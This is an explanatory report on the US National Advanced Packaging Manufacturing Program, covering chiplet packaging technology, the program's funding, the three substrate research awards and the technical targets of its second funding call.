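# The US National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program: Plans, Funding Calls and Awards

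## What advanced packaging is and what the 2023 vision paper proposed

The National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program (NAPMP) is a research program of the US Department of Commerce. It aims to build a US industry that assembles advanced computer chips into working packages, which companies do mostly in Asia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency, runs the program through the CHIPS R&D Office. Congress created the program in a defense law of January 2021 and funded it in August 2022. NIST's *The Vision for the National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program*, a short paper dated November 20, 2023, explained how the office planned to use about $3 billion.

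### Packages, chiplets and pitch

A bare chip is a thin piece of silicon that needs a package before anyone can use it. The package protects the chip from knocks, moisture and corrosion, spreads its heat, supplies it with power and connects it to other chips. It also makes the chip stable enough for engineers to test. Berger, the program's associate director, listed these functions in *NAPMP Overview and Update*.

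Manufacturers of conventional electronics put each chip in its own package and solder the packages onto a printed circuit board. The board's contacts are coarse and its copper tracks are long, leaving no room for a separate wire for every bit that two chips exchange. Instead, a serializer circuit combines many bits into one fast stream, which crosses the board to a deserializer that separates them again. This process uses chip area, power and time.

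In advanced packaging, engineers leave out the separate packages and place several bare chips side by side, or on top of one another, on a shared base called a substrate. The substrate holds the chips, wires them together and brings them power. The gaps between chips shrink to micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and data can cross on many short parallel wires with much simpler circuits at each end. A well-made assembly works almost as one large chip. On the program's web page, *National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program*, NIST credits the method with making recent advances in artificial intelligence possible.

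Iyer and Orji (2023), the program's director and deputy director, conceded that single-piece chips still outperformed multi-chip assemblies. They said this in *The Vision for the National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program*, a briefing they gave a week after the paper of the same title. But the biggest chips had reached the reticle limit, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Designers who want more circuitry than fits in that area have to split it into chiplets, small chips that each have one limited function and are made to be combined with others in a package. Combining parts from different factories, often in different materials, is called heterogeneous integration.

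Chiplets can also save money, since a defect ruins one small piece rather than a whole large chip. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), lists better yields and a free choice of suppliers among the benefits. The drawbacks it lists are higher upfront capital costs, the need for new design software, harder testing and more trouble with heat.

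How close an assembly comes to a single chip depends largely on pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires or contacts. If the contacts under a chip form a square grid with pitch *p*, each occupies an area of *p*². The number of contacts per unit of area is therefore 1/*p*², which rises a hundredfold when the pitch shrinks tenfold. A pitch of 100 micrometres (0.1 millimetres) gives 100 contacts per square millimetre, a pitch of 10 micrometres gives 10,000, and a pitch of 1 micrometre gives 1,000,000.

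That square law explains why the program's staff cared about the last few micrometres. In the slides he shared with Berger, program manager Bapiraju Vinnakota listed bond pitches of 50, 10, 2 and 1 micrometres and marked 2 and 1 as inflection points. Going from 50 to 1 raises the number of connections per square millimetre from 400 to a million. Iyer and Orji wanted to approach the pitch of the vertical connections inside a chip, which is below 1 micrometre. They put packaging's historical scaling at about tenfold, against a millionfold for silicon, but gave no units for either number, so the comparison is rough.

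### The law and the money

The program's legal basis is section 9906(d) of the fiscal 2021 defense authorization act, now in the U.S. Code under *Advanced microelectronics research and development*. If Congress provides the money, the subsection requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish the program, with NIST's director in charge, to strengthen advanced testing, assembly and packaging in the United States. It sets no budget or deadline. In 2022 Congress amended it to let the director make financial awards, including for construction.

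The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for incentives to build factories and $11 billion for research. The research money covers four programs: the packaging program, a public-private research consortium called the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a program in metrology (the science of measurement), and up to three manufacturing institutes.

Congress reserved only part of the $11 billion for particular programs. For fiscal 2022, *Frequently Asked Questions*, a Congressional Research Service guide by Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023), lists $2.5 billion for packaging, $2 billion for the technology center and $500 million for the other programs. The remaining $6 billion, spread over the next four years, was for all the programs together. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Commerce could divide this money as it liked and had no time limit for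 spending it.

By November 2023, the department had allocated $2.9 billion to packaging from fiscal 2022 and 2023 funds, about $400 million more than Congress had reserved for it. NIST's fiscal 2024 budget request included roughly another $95 million. Together, these amounts make up the "approximately $3 billion" in the vision paper.

### What the vision paper proposed

NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, presented the plan at Morgan State University in Baltimore. NIST wrote that within a decade the program's work, "coupled with CHIPS manufacturing incentives," would establish a self-sustaining, profitable, high-volume packaging industry, so that advanced chips made in the United States would also be packaged there. NIST gave no figure for "high-volume," such as a market share, a number of packages or a cost per unit, which makes it hard to say what would count as success in 2033.

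The engineering program had two aims, "scale-down" and "scale-out". Scale-down means shrinking the features on the package so that its wires, contacts and gaps approach those inside a chip in size. Scale-out means putting more chips on the substrate. Most of the difficulties come from pursuing both at once. NIST divided the work into six heavily interdependent research areas.

Materials and substrates came first because everything else sits on the substrate. NIST asked for substrates with several layers of fine wiring, a large area, little warping, and room for components inside the base itself. The material could be silicon, glass or organic compounds. NIST also allowed for fan-out wafer-level processing, in which a manufacturer embeds chips in a moulded wafer or panel and builds wiring that spreads beyond their edges. Equipment, tools and processes formed a separate area because these substrates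 require machines that can pattern them over a large area and place chiplets on them just as precisely. NIST expected to adapt much of this machinery from chip factories, or fabs.

Packing chips closer together makes it harder to deliver power and remove heat, so power delivery and thermal management had to advance along with the substrate. Iyer and Orji thought power delivery would probably require building wide-bandgap semiconductors, which tolerate higher voltages and temperatures than silicon, into the substrate. This would place another demand on substrate makers. Photonics and connectors covered the package's external links, by light, radio or wire, over distances from a few centimetres to kilometres.

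The last two areas concerned design. Co-design meant software that plans the chips and package together, modelling the particular substrate, assembly method and heat flow. The software also has to build in self-test and repair, because Iyer and Orji assumed that nobody could rework an assembly once it was bonded. A chiplet ecosystem meant a stock of reusable chiplets with common standards, and warehouses of bare chips, so that a designer could buy most of a product's parts ready-made. Vinnakota's target in 2024 was a substrate pitch of 10 micrometres at which ten people with $10 million could bring a product to market.

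The weakest part of the plan was that the whole vision relied on chiplets that many customers would reuse. Iyer and Orji said this had "not yet happened". Reuse depends on standards and buyers as much as on engineering. A company that designs chiplets only for its own processors can have excellent packaging without producing any chiplets that other companies can reuse.

NIST planned to combine the results in a piloting facility, a shared plant that would run the new methods as complete production sequences. Before a manufacturer adopted a method, staff would check its yield, its reliability and whether each new step worked with the steps around it. According to *CHIPS+ and Semiconductor Packaging*, a post from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sharing made economic sense because single firms would find such equipment too expensive and too difficult to run. Berger's slides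 suggested two or three standard processes, based on the three kinds of substrate, but nothing had been decided. Commerce later chose the nonprofit Natcast as operator, but the award was later cancelled. The vision paper did not divide the $3 billion between this plant and the six research areas; it promised only a first call for proposals, on substrates, in early 2024.

### How far behind the United States was

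NIST relied on a single source for Asia's lead in capacity, the November 2021 *North American Advanced Packaging Ecosystem Gap Assessment* from IPC, a trade association with roots in printed circuit boards that is now called the Global Electronics Association. *An Analysis of the North American Semiconductor and Advanced Packaging Ecosystem* (2022), SMT007 Magazine's reprint of IPC's summary, reports the assessment's best-known figure, that North America had just 3 percent of world production in advanced packaging.

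A chart in the same summary, also printed in SMT007 Magazine, attributes the 3 percent figure to the Department of Defense and applies it to packaging in general. Other counts fit that broader reading. Varadarajan and colleagues put 97 percent of all assembly, testing and packaging outside the United States, with nearly 60 percent of world capacity in China and Taiwan. CSIS cited a 2021 database in which 46 of 373 outsourced packaging plants, about 12 percent, were in the United States, though many American plants are small. The 3 percent figure is good evidence about packaging as a whole but weaker evidence about advanced packaging.

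In advanced packaging, IPC found that the United States had almost no ability to make the most complex substrates, according to the summary in SMT007 Magazine. A new substrate factory would cost about $1 billion, need some 1,000 workers and compete with market leaders that had more than 20 years' head start in know-how. Amkor, the world's second-largest packaging contractor, had its headquarters in the United States but no assembly plant in North America.

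IPC rated the country's 25 or more smaller contractors more favorably, describing many as capable but short of capacity. A columnist at 3D InCites, a trade site for packaging engineers, reviewed IPC's list and disagreed, saying that no company on it did the state-of-the-art work that chiplets need. If the columnist is right, the gap was wider than IPC reported, because the contractors lacked skill as well as capacity.

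NIST named three American strengths to offset this: chip design software, manufacturing equipment, and research in fields such as new materials, memory and photonics. Figures from Varadarajan and colleagues support the first two. They credit the United States with 68 percent of the value added in design software and core chip designs and 47 percent in manufacturing equipment. But those shares are based on where companies have their headquarters, while the packaging figures are based on where plants are located. An American equipment maker can sell its machines to a packaging company in Taiwan as easily as to one in Arizona.

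IPC welcomed the vision paper as "a big step" on the day it came out, but also called for public support for making substrates and circuit boards. Chris Mitchell, its head of government relations, warned that making more chips without matching growth in packaging, boards and assembly would probably lengthen the supply chain, since American-made chips would still go to Asia for finishing. IPC's members make circuit boards, so they stood to benefit from the support it requested. Its argument still holds for substrates, which NIST had already put first. But NIST was offering research funds, while IPC had asked in 2021 for at least $1 billion to build substrate factories.

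### Could research create a profitable industry?

Commerce did not expect to win back ordinary packaging. Locascio called that "cost prohibitive" in March 2023, in remarks quoted by Sargent and colleagues, and argued for moving straight to advanced methods, for which the country had "little to no capacity". CSIS's *Advanced Packaging and the Future of Moore's Law* noted that advanced packaging has better margins. Yet American firms had put nearly all their advanced capacity in Asia too, partly because labor was cheaper there.

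The most detailed doubts came that same month from Scott Sikorski of IBM Research, speaking for an industry coalition that wanted the work to return. *A Framework for reshoring of the Outsourced Assembly and Test (OSAT) industry* (Sikorski, 2023) showed that the three largest contractors had average gross margins of 14 to 18 percent over five years and had their main plants in low-cost Asia. In 2021, Amkor spent an estimated $780 million on capital for packaging, more than its net income of $646 million. American customers were mostly not asking for American packaging, and neither the contractors nor their suppliers would move without the other.

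Sikorski also worked out what a modest ambition would take. A fifth of the $40 billion world market for outsourced packaging is $8 billion, and the United States had about $1 billion. At roughly $0.5 billion of business per full-sized factory, closing the gap meant 14 new factories. He thought this hard but not hopeless, and listed six conditions:

- customers who insist on American packaging, perhaps under a government mandate
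- a growing world market
- continuing subsidies
- heavy automation
- training programs
- suppliers who move together with the contractors

NAPMP appears by name in only one of them, training. Research could plausibly help with automation as well. It cannot do much about demand.

NIST's stated goal paired the program with the $39 billion in grants for factories. The law behind those grants, U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives*, covers plants for assembly, testing and advanced packaging, and NIST's *CHIPS for America Releases Vision for Approximately $3 Billion National Advanced Packaging* described the companies receiving the grants as places to use the new methods. However, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had pointed out in 2022 that the law allowed funding for packaging but did not require it, and had urged Commerce to favor fabs with a packaging plant alongside.

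Companies began to plan such plants. In May 2024, Varadarajan and colleagues listed a $2 billion Amkor plant in Peoria, Arizona, to package chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would make nearby for Apple, along with planned investments of $3.5 billion by Intel in New Mexico and about $4 billion by SK Hynix in Indiana. They still expected cost to keep most packaging out of the United States, except at some advanced plants near new fabs. Those plants are roughly the industry NIST had described. But the companies made these plans before the program gave out any research awards, so the plans are evidence that the incentives had an effect, but not yet that the research did. It is also unclear whether such plants can survive without subsidies. Sikorski's conditions included continuing subsidies, while NIST had promised an industry that would sustain itself.

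## The first call and the three substrate projects, 2024 to January 2025

NIST opened the program's first competition, on substrates, on February 28, 2024. The notice, *National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program (NAPMP) Materials & Substrates* (2024), offered about $300 million, in awards of up to roughly $100 million each over at most five years. NIST aimed to speed up American research on packaging materials and substrates, move the results into American factories, build lasting capacity for developing and making substrates, and train workers. Applicants did not have to contribute their own money, though NIST preferred those who did. Recipients could not spend the award on construction.

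Applicants could work on organic materials (including fan-out), glass, or semiconductors, which in practice meant silicon. NIST excluded ordinary circuit boards, small substrates and interposers. An interposer is a thin slice, usually of silicon, that carries fine wiring between the chips and a coarser substrate below. Interposers were the usual way to get dense wiring into a package, so their exclusion suggests that NIST wanted a single substrate to replace both layers. Phil Garrou, a packaging expert who advises the Defense Department, wrote in 3D InCites that engineers would need tighter definitions of the excluded items. His concern was reasonable, since a silicon substrate with fine wiring on its surface looks much like a large interposer.

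### What engineers had to build

NIST set different targets for the three materials:

| Target | Organic | Glass | Silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire width and spacing | 1 µm each | 0.5 µm each | 0.25 µm each |
| Wiring pitch | 2 µm | 1 µm | 0.5 µm |
| Diameter of vias between layers | 1 µm | 0.5 µm | 0.25 µm |
| Wiring layers | 10 per side, or 15 on one side for fan-out | 10 per side | 15 per side |
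| Maximum size | 500 × 500 mm | 500 × 500 mm, or 300 mm across | 210 × 210 mm, or 300 mm across |
| Maximum thickness | 3 mm | 2 mm | 1 mm |

Wiring pitch determines how many wires can leave the edge of a chip. At a pitch of *p* micrometres, each millimetre of edge has room for 1,000/*p* wires per layer. That gives 500 wires at the organic target, 1,000 at the glass target and 2,000 at the silicon target.

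Finer wires also have higher resistance. NIST allowed copper as thick as the pitch, so a wire could be twice as tall as it was wide, with a cross-section of *p*²/2. Halving the pitch quarters the cross-section and quadruples the resistance per millimetre. A wire at the silicon target therefore has 16 times the resistance of one of the same length at the organic target. For this reason, designers use the finest wires for short connections between neighbouring chips and carry power in thick copper.

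A via is a vertical connection. Small vias join one wiring layer to the next, and NIST wanted them as narrow as the wires. Larger ones, less than 100 µm wide, pass through the whole core and bring up power and signals from the circuit board. Extra layers give the wires room to cross. The layer targets were ambitious. NIST wanted 15 layers from fan-out, while a speaker at a 2025 panel covered by 3D InCites said that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had qualified nine layers of organic wiring in one of its packages and demonstrated 11.

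The size targets follow from the shape of the raw material. Silicon comes in round wafers 300 mm across, and the largest square that fits inside one is about 212 mm on each side. Glass and organic materials come in rectangular panels. A 500 mm panel holds 25 packages measuring 100 mm on each side, ignoring the gaps for cutting, while a 300 mm wafer holds four.

NIST set two flatness requirements. The first, coplanarity, applied to the small area under one chip, where the height had to vary by less than 0.5 µm across as much as 10 mm. Copper contacts bonded without solder have little give, so a low spot can leave a connection open. The second covered warpage, the bending of the whole substrate. NIST required only that the substrate stay flat enough for lithography at the chosen line width, so outsiders have no figure against which to check a project. A lithography machine keeps its image sharp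 over a small range of heights, and that range shrinks as the lines get finer.

Much of the warpage comes from heat. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree Celsius, and NIST wanted the finished substrate to expand by 6 to 10. If the substrate expands by 8, heating it and a 10 mm chip by 100 degrees makes the substrate under the chip grow about 5 µm more than the chip, which is two and a half times the wiring pitch of the organic target.

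For each target, applicants had to state whether they would exceed it, meet it, partly meet it or not need it. They could fall short of a target only if they showed an advance on the world's best.

Each project had to run in four phases of three to 18 months, and the office could continue, revise or stop the work between phases. A team would first show that it could make prototypes, then work toward the technical targets, and in the third phase build demonstration devices with chiplets attached, in lots of about 25. In the last phase it would increase the lots to about 250 substrates and supply at least 100 at cost to other research projects. Even a fully successful project would therefore end at pilot scale, far short of the high-volume industry that NIST had promised. To plan for higher volumes, each team had to write a business plan with likely customers and costs. NIST did not require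 all production to be in the United States, but teams that planned to produce abroad had to explain why.

### From 110 concept papers to three awards

Applicants had just over six weeks, until April 12, to submit a concept paper. Those NIST invited to submit a full application had until July 3. Reviewers used four criteria at both stages: relevance to economic and national security, scientific and technical merit, project management, and the plan for bringing the technology to market. The first two counted most for full applications. Reviewers gave no numerical scores. NIST could also consider the variety of topics, regions and institutions, which may help explain why it chose one project for each material, each in a different state.

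NIST received 110 concept papers, apparently invited eight applicants to continue, and received eight full applications, according to *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs*, which the Commerce Department's inspector general published in June 2025. If NIST invited only eight, it rejected about 93 percent of the concept papers. Three of the eight full applications won.

On November 21, 2024, the department announced that it was entering negotiations with Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University over as much as $100 million each. NIST's *CHIPS for America Announces up to $300 million in Funding* put the expected total, including private money, at over $470 million. NIST's award pages, *Absolics Inc*, *Applied Materials* and *Arizona State University*, list expected co-investments of $89 million, $54 million and $30 million. With the full federal share of $300 million, the total is $473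 million.

The negotiations allowed NIST to refine the milestones and set targets for each phase. In the November announcement, NIST expected all three recipients to "meet or exceed" its technical targets, a firmer expectation than it had stated in the call. It finalized the awards at the full $100 million each on January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces $1.4 Billion in Final Awards* (2025) covers both these awards and $1.1 billion for Natcast to run the piloting facility.

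### Absolics: a core of glass

The core of a conventional substrate is a sheet of epoxy stiffened with glass fiber. Absolics, a subsidiary of the Korean company SKC, uses a solid glass core instead. The hardest part is making vias, the copper-filled holes through the glass. *Process Integration and Reliability Challenges of Through-Glass Vias for Glass-Based Advanced Packaging* (Park, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods. Manufacturers can drill the holes with a laser, or use the laser to alter narrow channels in the glass that a chemical then etches away. Copper sticks poorly to glass, so manufacturers coat the walls of each hole with a metal such as titanium, add a thin seed layer of copper, and electroplate more copper until the hole is full. Any gap in the seed layer can make the copper grow unevenly and leave a void. After filling the holes, manufacturers add wiring layers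 to both faces of the glass.

Glass has a smooth surface, keeps its shape and loses little of a fast signal's strength. Manufacturers can adjust its composition to change how much it expands. In a conference talk, Absolics (2025) presented the glass core as a replacement for both the silicon interposer and the substrate below it that allows denser wiring and larger packages.

The main weakness of glass is cracking. Copper expands more than glass, so repeated heating concentrates stress around every via. According to Park and colleagues, this can crack the glass, peel the copper from the wall of the hole or push it out. Manufacturers can relieve the stress by filling part of the hole with a softer material, but this adds steps in which they can misalign or damage the via. Drilling, polishing and cutting also leave tiny flaws where cracks can start, according to *Numerical Investigation of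 Crack Suppression Strategies in Ultra-Thin Glass Substrates*. Glass also conducts heat poorly.

Absolics had more than 30 partners. The most important was Georgia Tech, whose Packaging Research Center had worked with the company on the technology behind its factory. Muhannad Bakir, the center's director, became associate director of the new project, responsible for research and training. The team promised to improve on existing glass panel technology, test the panels in prototype devices and transfer the results quickly to Absolics' low-volume plant in Covington, Georgia. NIST described the team's targets as "aggressive" but gave no figures on the award page.

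The Covington plant had a separate federal award of up to $75 million from the $39 billion set aside for factories. A different office, the CHIPS Program Office, managed it. The money supported substrate development and also construction, which the research award could not fund. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with Absolics* described a nonbinding agreement that the department and the company signed in May 2024. NIST announced the final award on December 5, with the money to be paid as the company reached construction, production and commercial milestones.

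The plant had already opened that fall and had about 200 workers by the end of the year, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. NIST's *Absolics (Georgia)* put capital spending at $343 million, with first deliveries due in 2025 and production capacity in 2027. The two awards together offered Absolics up to $175 million. Of the three recipients, only Absolics had its own substrate factory where the research could be used.

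### Applied Materials: a core of silicon

Applied Materials, based in Santa Clara, California, makes machines for chip factories. Its engineers and two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the silicon core in autumn 2025 in *Wafer Level Substrates with Si-Core and Hybrid Organic/Inorganic Interconnect* (Verhaverbeke, Chen and colleagues). One of the five authors, Subramanian Iyer, was directing the packaging program when NIST issued the call. The paper is the developers' own case for the design, so it is not an independent test.

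The engineers start with a standard 300 mm silicon wafer, 775 µm thick, which they can grind down to as little as 100 µm. They drill holes through it with a laser. Because silicon conducts electricity, the copper in each hole needs insulation, so they fill the hole with epoxy, drill a narrower hole through the epoxy and plate copper inside it.

Next they build wiring in organic material on both faces at once, keeping them balanced so that the wafer does not bend. This wiring has thick copper for power and for long runs across the substrate. On top they add finer wiring in silicon dioxide, using the chip-factory method of cutting trenches, filling them with copper and polishing the surface flat. Finally they press chips onto the surface and heat the assembly until copper bonds directly to copper.

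Because the core and the chips are both silicon, they expand at nearly the same rate when heated, and contacts can be very close together. The core can also hold capacitors, power switches or cooling channels. Verhaverbeke and colleagues argue that removing the interposer shortens the electrical path and makes the package cheaper. They had bonded chips at a pitch of 10 µm and showed a substrate with three organic layers on each side, compared with the target of 15 wiring layers per side.

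The greater limitation is the size of the wafer. Applied Materials notes on its product pages that only a few large packages fit on a 300 mm wafer, and that the industry is looking to panels of up to 600 mm, but its project was for 300 mm substrates. The company promised to scale up the silicon core with ten collaborators and to validate it in demonstration devices. NIST did not name the collaborators on the award page. Since Applied Materials sells machines rather than substrates, high-volume production would probably require another manufacturer to adopt the process.

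### Arizona State University: a moulded core

The third project, SHIELD USA, built on fan-out wafer-level processing. Arizona State led it with Deca Technologies, an Arizona packaging company. In ordinary fan-out, the chips shift slightly as the plastic moulded around them hardens. With Deca's Adaptive Patterning, a camera records where each chip ended up, and software redraws the wiring to fit. A fixed mask cannot print a different pattern for every unit, so this method needs a machine that writes the pattern directly.

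SHIELD USA's engineers planned to apply the same technique to the substrate itself. They would mould small components and blocks of vertical wiring into a core, add fine wiring and attach chiplets on top. Arizona State University's *Building an innovative and robust domestic advanced packaging ecosystem* gives numerical goals. The width and spacing of the wires would shrink from 2 µm to 0.5 µm, half the size NIST had asked for in organic substrates. The chiplets' contact pitch would shrink from 25 µm to 2 µm, raising the number of contacts per square millimetre from 1,600 to 250,000. Connections through the core would have a pitch of 20 µm.

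Fan-out had the longest commercial record of the three approaches. Leading smartphones already used Deca's version, according to ASU News' *ASU and Deca Technologies selected to lead $100M SHIELD USA project* (2024). But phone packages are small, and large moulded substrates are harder to keep in shape. *A Review of Non-Laser and Laser Machining for Through-Glass via Fabrication* gives poor dimensional stability and limited wiring density as the main drawbacks of traditional organic substrates. SHIELD USA aimed to improve both stability and density.

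According to Arizona State University (2025), the researchers would use 300 mm wafers and 600 mm panels at its MacroTechnology Works in Tempe, which has 49,000 square feet of cleanroom. AMD, NXP, Analog Devices and others would provide test chips and help with design and testing. IBM and SkyWater Technology would help bring the process into American factories. Deca's business is licensing its technology, and the team planned to license the results to several manufacturers. This could spread the technology more widely than a single plant would, if manufacturers chose to license it.

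### How the materials compare

| | Glass core | Silicon core | Moulded organic core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatness | Better than organic, worse than silicon once chips are attached | Best match to the chips | Most likely to warp |
| Wiring pitch | 1 µm target | 0.5 µm target | 2 µm target; Arizona State aimed for 1 µm |
| Format | Panels of about 500 mm | 300 mm wafers | 300 mm wafers and 600 mm panels |
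| Fragility | Cracks at vias and cut edges | Also brittle, but expands with the chips | Least brittle |
| Cost of the material | Below silicon | Highest | Low, with established suppliers |

Glass is flatter than organic materials, which its advocates usually compare it with, but not flatter than silicon. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) puts the warpage of glass interposers at about ten times that of silicon ones, enough to make large ones impractical without design changes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Panel-Level Packaging’s Second Wave Meets Engineering Reality* reports that glass warps less than organic substrates but fails in other ways, which manufacturers can fix only with new materials.

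Panel size favors glass and organic cores. The 500 mm target was close to what industry was already adopting. Tom's Hardware's *Glass substrate roadmaps examined* reports that Dai Nippon Printing in Japan chose panels of 510 by 515 mm for its glass pilot line. A larger panel spreads the cost of each processing step over more packages, but a crack or misaligned layer can ruin more of them at once.

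A cheaper substrate can make the whole product more expensive. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chiplet systems, compares ways of assembling an 800 mm² processor that has been split into chiplets. Silicon costs more than organic material, yet in one comparison the organic system cost more overall because its coarser contacts needed larger connection circuits on every chiplet, which took up expensive chip area. That result assumes today's coarse organic contacts. If Arizona State reached a contact pitch of 2 µm, most of this extra cost would disappear, and the organic core could combine cheap material with compact chiplets.

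## The second call: five research areas and up to $1.6 billion

The substrate projects covered only the base of a package. To build a complete package, engineers also need machines that place chips on the base, ways to power and cool the chips, links to other packages, chiplets to assemble, and software to design it all. These were the vision paper's five remaining research areas, and NIST put them into a single competition.

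NIST's July 9 notice of intent, *CHIPS National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program (NAPMP) Advanced Packaging Research and Development* (2024), outlined the competition so that companies and universities could start forming teams. The call, NIST's *National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program (NAPMP) Advanced Packaging Research and Development (R&D)*, followed on October 18. Concept papers were due on December 20, according to NIST's web page *Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2024). NIST would then give the applicants it invited 60 days to submit full applications.

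In July, NIST expected to let one proposal cover several research areas. In October, it limited each concept paper to a single area, though an organization could submit one paper for each area. Narrower proposals are easier to compare, but the change left NIST with more of the work of combining the results.

### The budget

| Research area | Total funding | Largest award |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and processes | $450 million | $150 million |
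| Power and heat | $250 million | $50 million |
| Connectors | $250 million | $100 million |
| Chiplets | $300 million | $75 million |
| Design tools | $250 million | $100 million |

Funding for the five areas adds up to $1.5 billion. NIST also planned to reserve up to $50 million for prototypes, which brings the total to the $1.55 billion stated in the call. Recipients could receive the prototype money only once the piloting facility had working processes.

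In its press release, NIST gave the total as $1.6 billion. This is a reasonable rounding, but it may also be left over from an earlier budget, since NIST had already used the same number in July. NIST also described the $50 million in the release as an addition to the $1.6 billion, which does not match the arithmetic in the call.

Together with the $300 million for substrates and the $1.1 billion for Natcast's piloting facility, the second call would have brought the program's commitments to $2.95 billion, almost its entire budget.

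### Equipment and processes

NIST wanted machines and processes that could work at the dimensions set in the first call, because fine wiring on a substrate is of little use if no machine can place chips on it accurately enough. NIST divided the work into five clusters of related steps.

Production starts with singulation, the cutting of a finished wafer into separate chiplets. Rough edges keep chiplets from sitting close together, and stray particles spoil the bonds. NIST therefore excluded proposals that would only improve conventional sawing. It wanted cuts accurate to 0.5 µm, cracks extending no more than 0.5 µm from the edge, and a throughput of at least ten 300 mm wafers an hour.

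A second machine then positions the chiplets on the substrate and bonds them. NIST set a maximum contact pitch of 10 µm, which was eventually to shrink to 1 µm or less. Conventional solder was out of scope because, when melted, it can join contacts this close together. Teams could instead press heated contacts together or use hybrid bonding, which directly joins the copper contacts and the insulation around them. The machine had to place each contact within 10 percent of the pitch, or 0.1 µm at a pitch of 1 µm. Gaps between chiplets had to be under 10 µm, although a table in the same document gives 12 µm. High precision usually makes a machine slower, but NIST still wanted over 1,000 chiplets an hour (one every 3.6 seconds), including surface preparation.

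The stacking cluster covered stacks of six to 24 chiplets, with a pitch of about 1 µm between layers. In collective processing, engineers fix many chiplets to a temporary carrier and thin, polish or clean them at once. They might also bond the whole array to the substrate in one step. In finishing, they add power parts, cooling, connectors and protective films, then test the assembly and cut the substrate into separate packages.

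A team could work on one or more clusters, or join several into a complete production sequence. To prove a complete sequence, the team had to build a test assembly of at least 25 chiplets with over a million connections in daisy chains. Current in a daisy chain flows through many joints one after another, so a single open joint stops it and engineers can detect the fault.

An assembly with a million connections needs extremely reliable joints. If each joint fails independently with probability *q*, the chance that all *N* joints work is (1 − *q*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*qN*). With a million joints and a failure rate of one in a million, only about 37 percent of assemblies would have no bad joints. Reaching 99 percent would require a failure rate of about one in 100 million. Products can tolerate some bad joints if their circuits can work around them, and NIST asked the chiplet teams for interfaces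 that could do this.

Equipment teams had to start installing their machines in the piloting facility in the third year and train its staff to run them. To help teams meet this schedule, NIST required the members responsible for key machines to already be active commercial manufacturers. A team proposing a better bonder, for example, was supposed to include a company that made bonders. The rule improved the odds of getting a working machine in time but made it hard for a start-up with a new idea to compete without an established partner.

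### Power and heat

Densely packed chips draw a large current at a low voltage. NIST wanted teams to deliver more than 2 kilowatts to a package at less than 1 volt, which takes more than 2,500 amperes at 0.8 volts. NIST's own example, 2,000 amperes at 0.8 volts, comes to only 1.6 kilowatts. The heat lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so designers try to convert the supply to its final low voltage as close to the chips as possible.

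The voltage also has to stay steady when the workload changes. NIST limited the impedance of the power network, a measure of how much the voltage shifts when the current changes, to 0.025 milliohms. If the chips suddenly drew another 1,000 amperes, the voltage would fall by 0.025 volts, about 3 percent of the 0.8-volt supply. Voltage regulators had to be more than 95 percent efficient at both low and full power. Even at 95 percent, the regulators for a 2-kilowatt package would give off about 100 watts of heat.

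Cooling systems had to handle more than 4 watts per square millimetre, or 400 watts from a chiplet 10 mm on each side. The hottest point on a chiplet could be at most 10°C above the average. Stacking makes cooling harder because heat from the lower chiplets must pass through or around the upper ones. NIST asked teams to demonstrate power delivery on a block three chiplets wide, three deep and three high, in which the middle chiplet has neighbours on every side.

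Better cooling could encourage designers to use more power, so NIST said it would like computing efficiency to rise a hundredfold over 2024 levels within five years. This was not a requirement, and a cooling team could have done little to achieve it alone.

Teams had to supply 100 to 1,000 samples of their power or cooling solutions to other research projects. Teams working on models also had to make test chiplets with built-in heaters and temperature readings at least every 0.2 mm. Engineers could use these chiplets to test a cooling method before the real processor existed. NIST excluded batteries, conventional air cooling and solutions that fit only one product.

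### Connectors

This area covered data links between packages. For packages 5 to 25 mm apart, NIST wanted more than 10 terabits per second through each millimetre of edge, at about 10 gigabits per second per channel. That works out at 1,000 channels per millimetre, the same as the number of wires the first call's glass target allowed in one layer. For links of up to about a metre, and for optical fibres of up to about a kilometre, the target was a total of more than 100 terabits per second.

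All the links had to use less than 0.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, counting everything the link needed, including lasers and error correction. A link's power consumption is its data rate multiplied by its energy per bit, so 100 terabits per second at 0.1 picojoules per bit takes 10 watts. At 1 picojoule per bit it would take 100 watts, and the package's cooling system would have to remove that heat along with the heat from the processors. NIST set the same limit for a kilometre of fibre as for a few millimetres of wire, so the target was probably harder to meet for the long links.

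Applicants also had to calculate a figure of merit for their design, or justify using another measure:

(bandwidth × link length ÷ edge length) ÷ (energy per bit × transceiver area × latency)

The transceiver is the circuitry that sends and receives the data, and latency is the delay from one end to the other. With this formula, a team could not present a link as fast without accounting for the chip area and energy it used. But the formula treats the factors as interchangeable, so a link that uses twice the energy and half the area gets the same score, even if the package has area to spare and is already too hot.

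Teams had to show that they could make a first prototype within three months of an award. By the last phase they had to produce at least ten lots of 100 samples, enough to test reliability.

### Chiplets

In the call, NIST explained that chiplet designers still sent data over a few fast wires, much as they would on a circuit board. To justify the cost of the circuits this required, companies made their chiplets bigger, until some were almost as complex as a full chip. Using hundreds or thousands of slower wires, at a contact pitch of 10 µm or less, might make small chiplets worthwhile.

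Each team had to develop an interface of this kind. In high-performance systems, it had to use less than 0.1 picojoules per bit and deliver data in under 4 nanoseconds. Teams also had to define sockets, which are standard positions in a package with fixed dimensions, contacts and power supply. A designer could then replace one chiplet with another that fits the same socket. NIST wanted fewer than 10 kinds of socket and fewer than 20 kinds of chiplet in each set.

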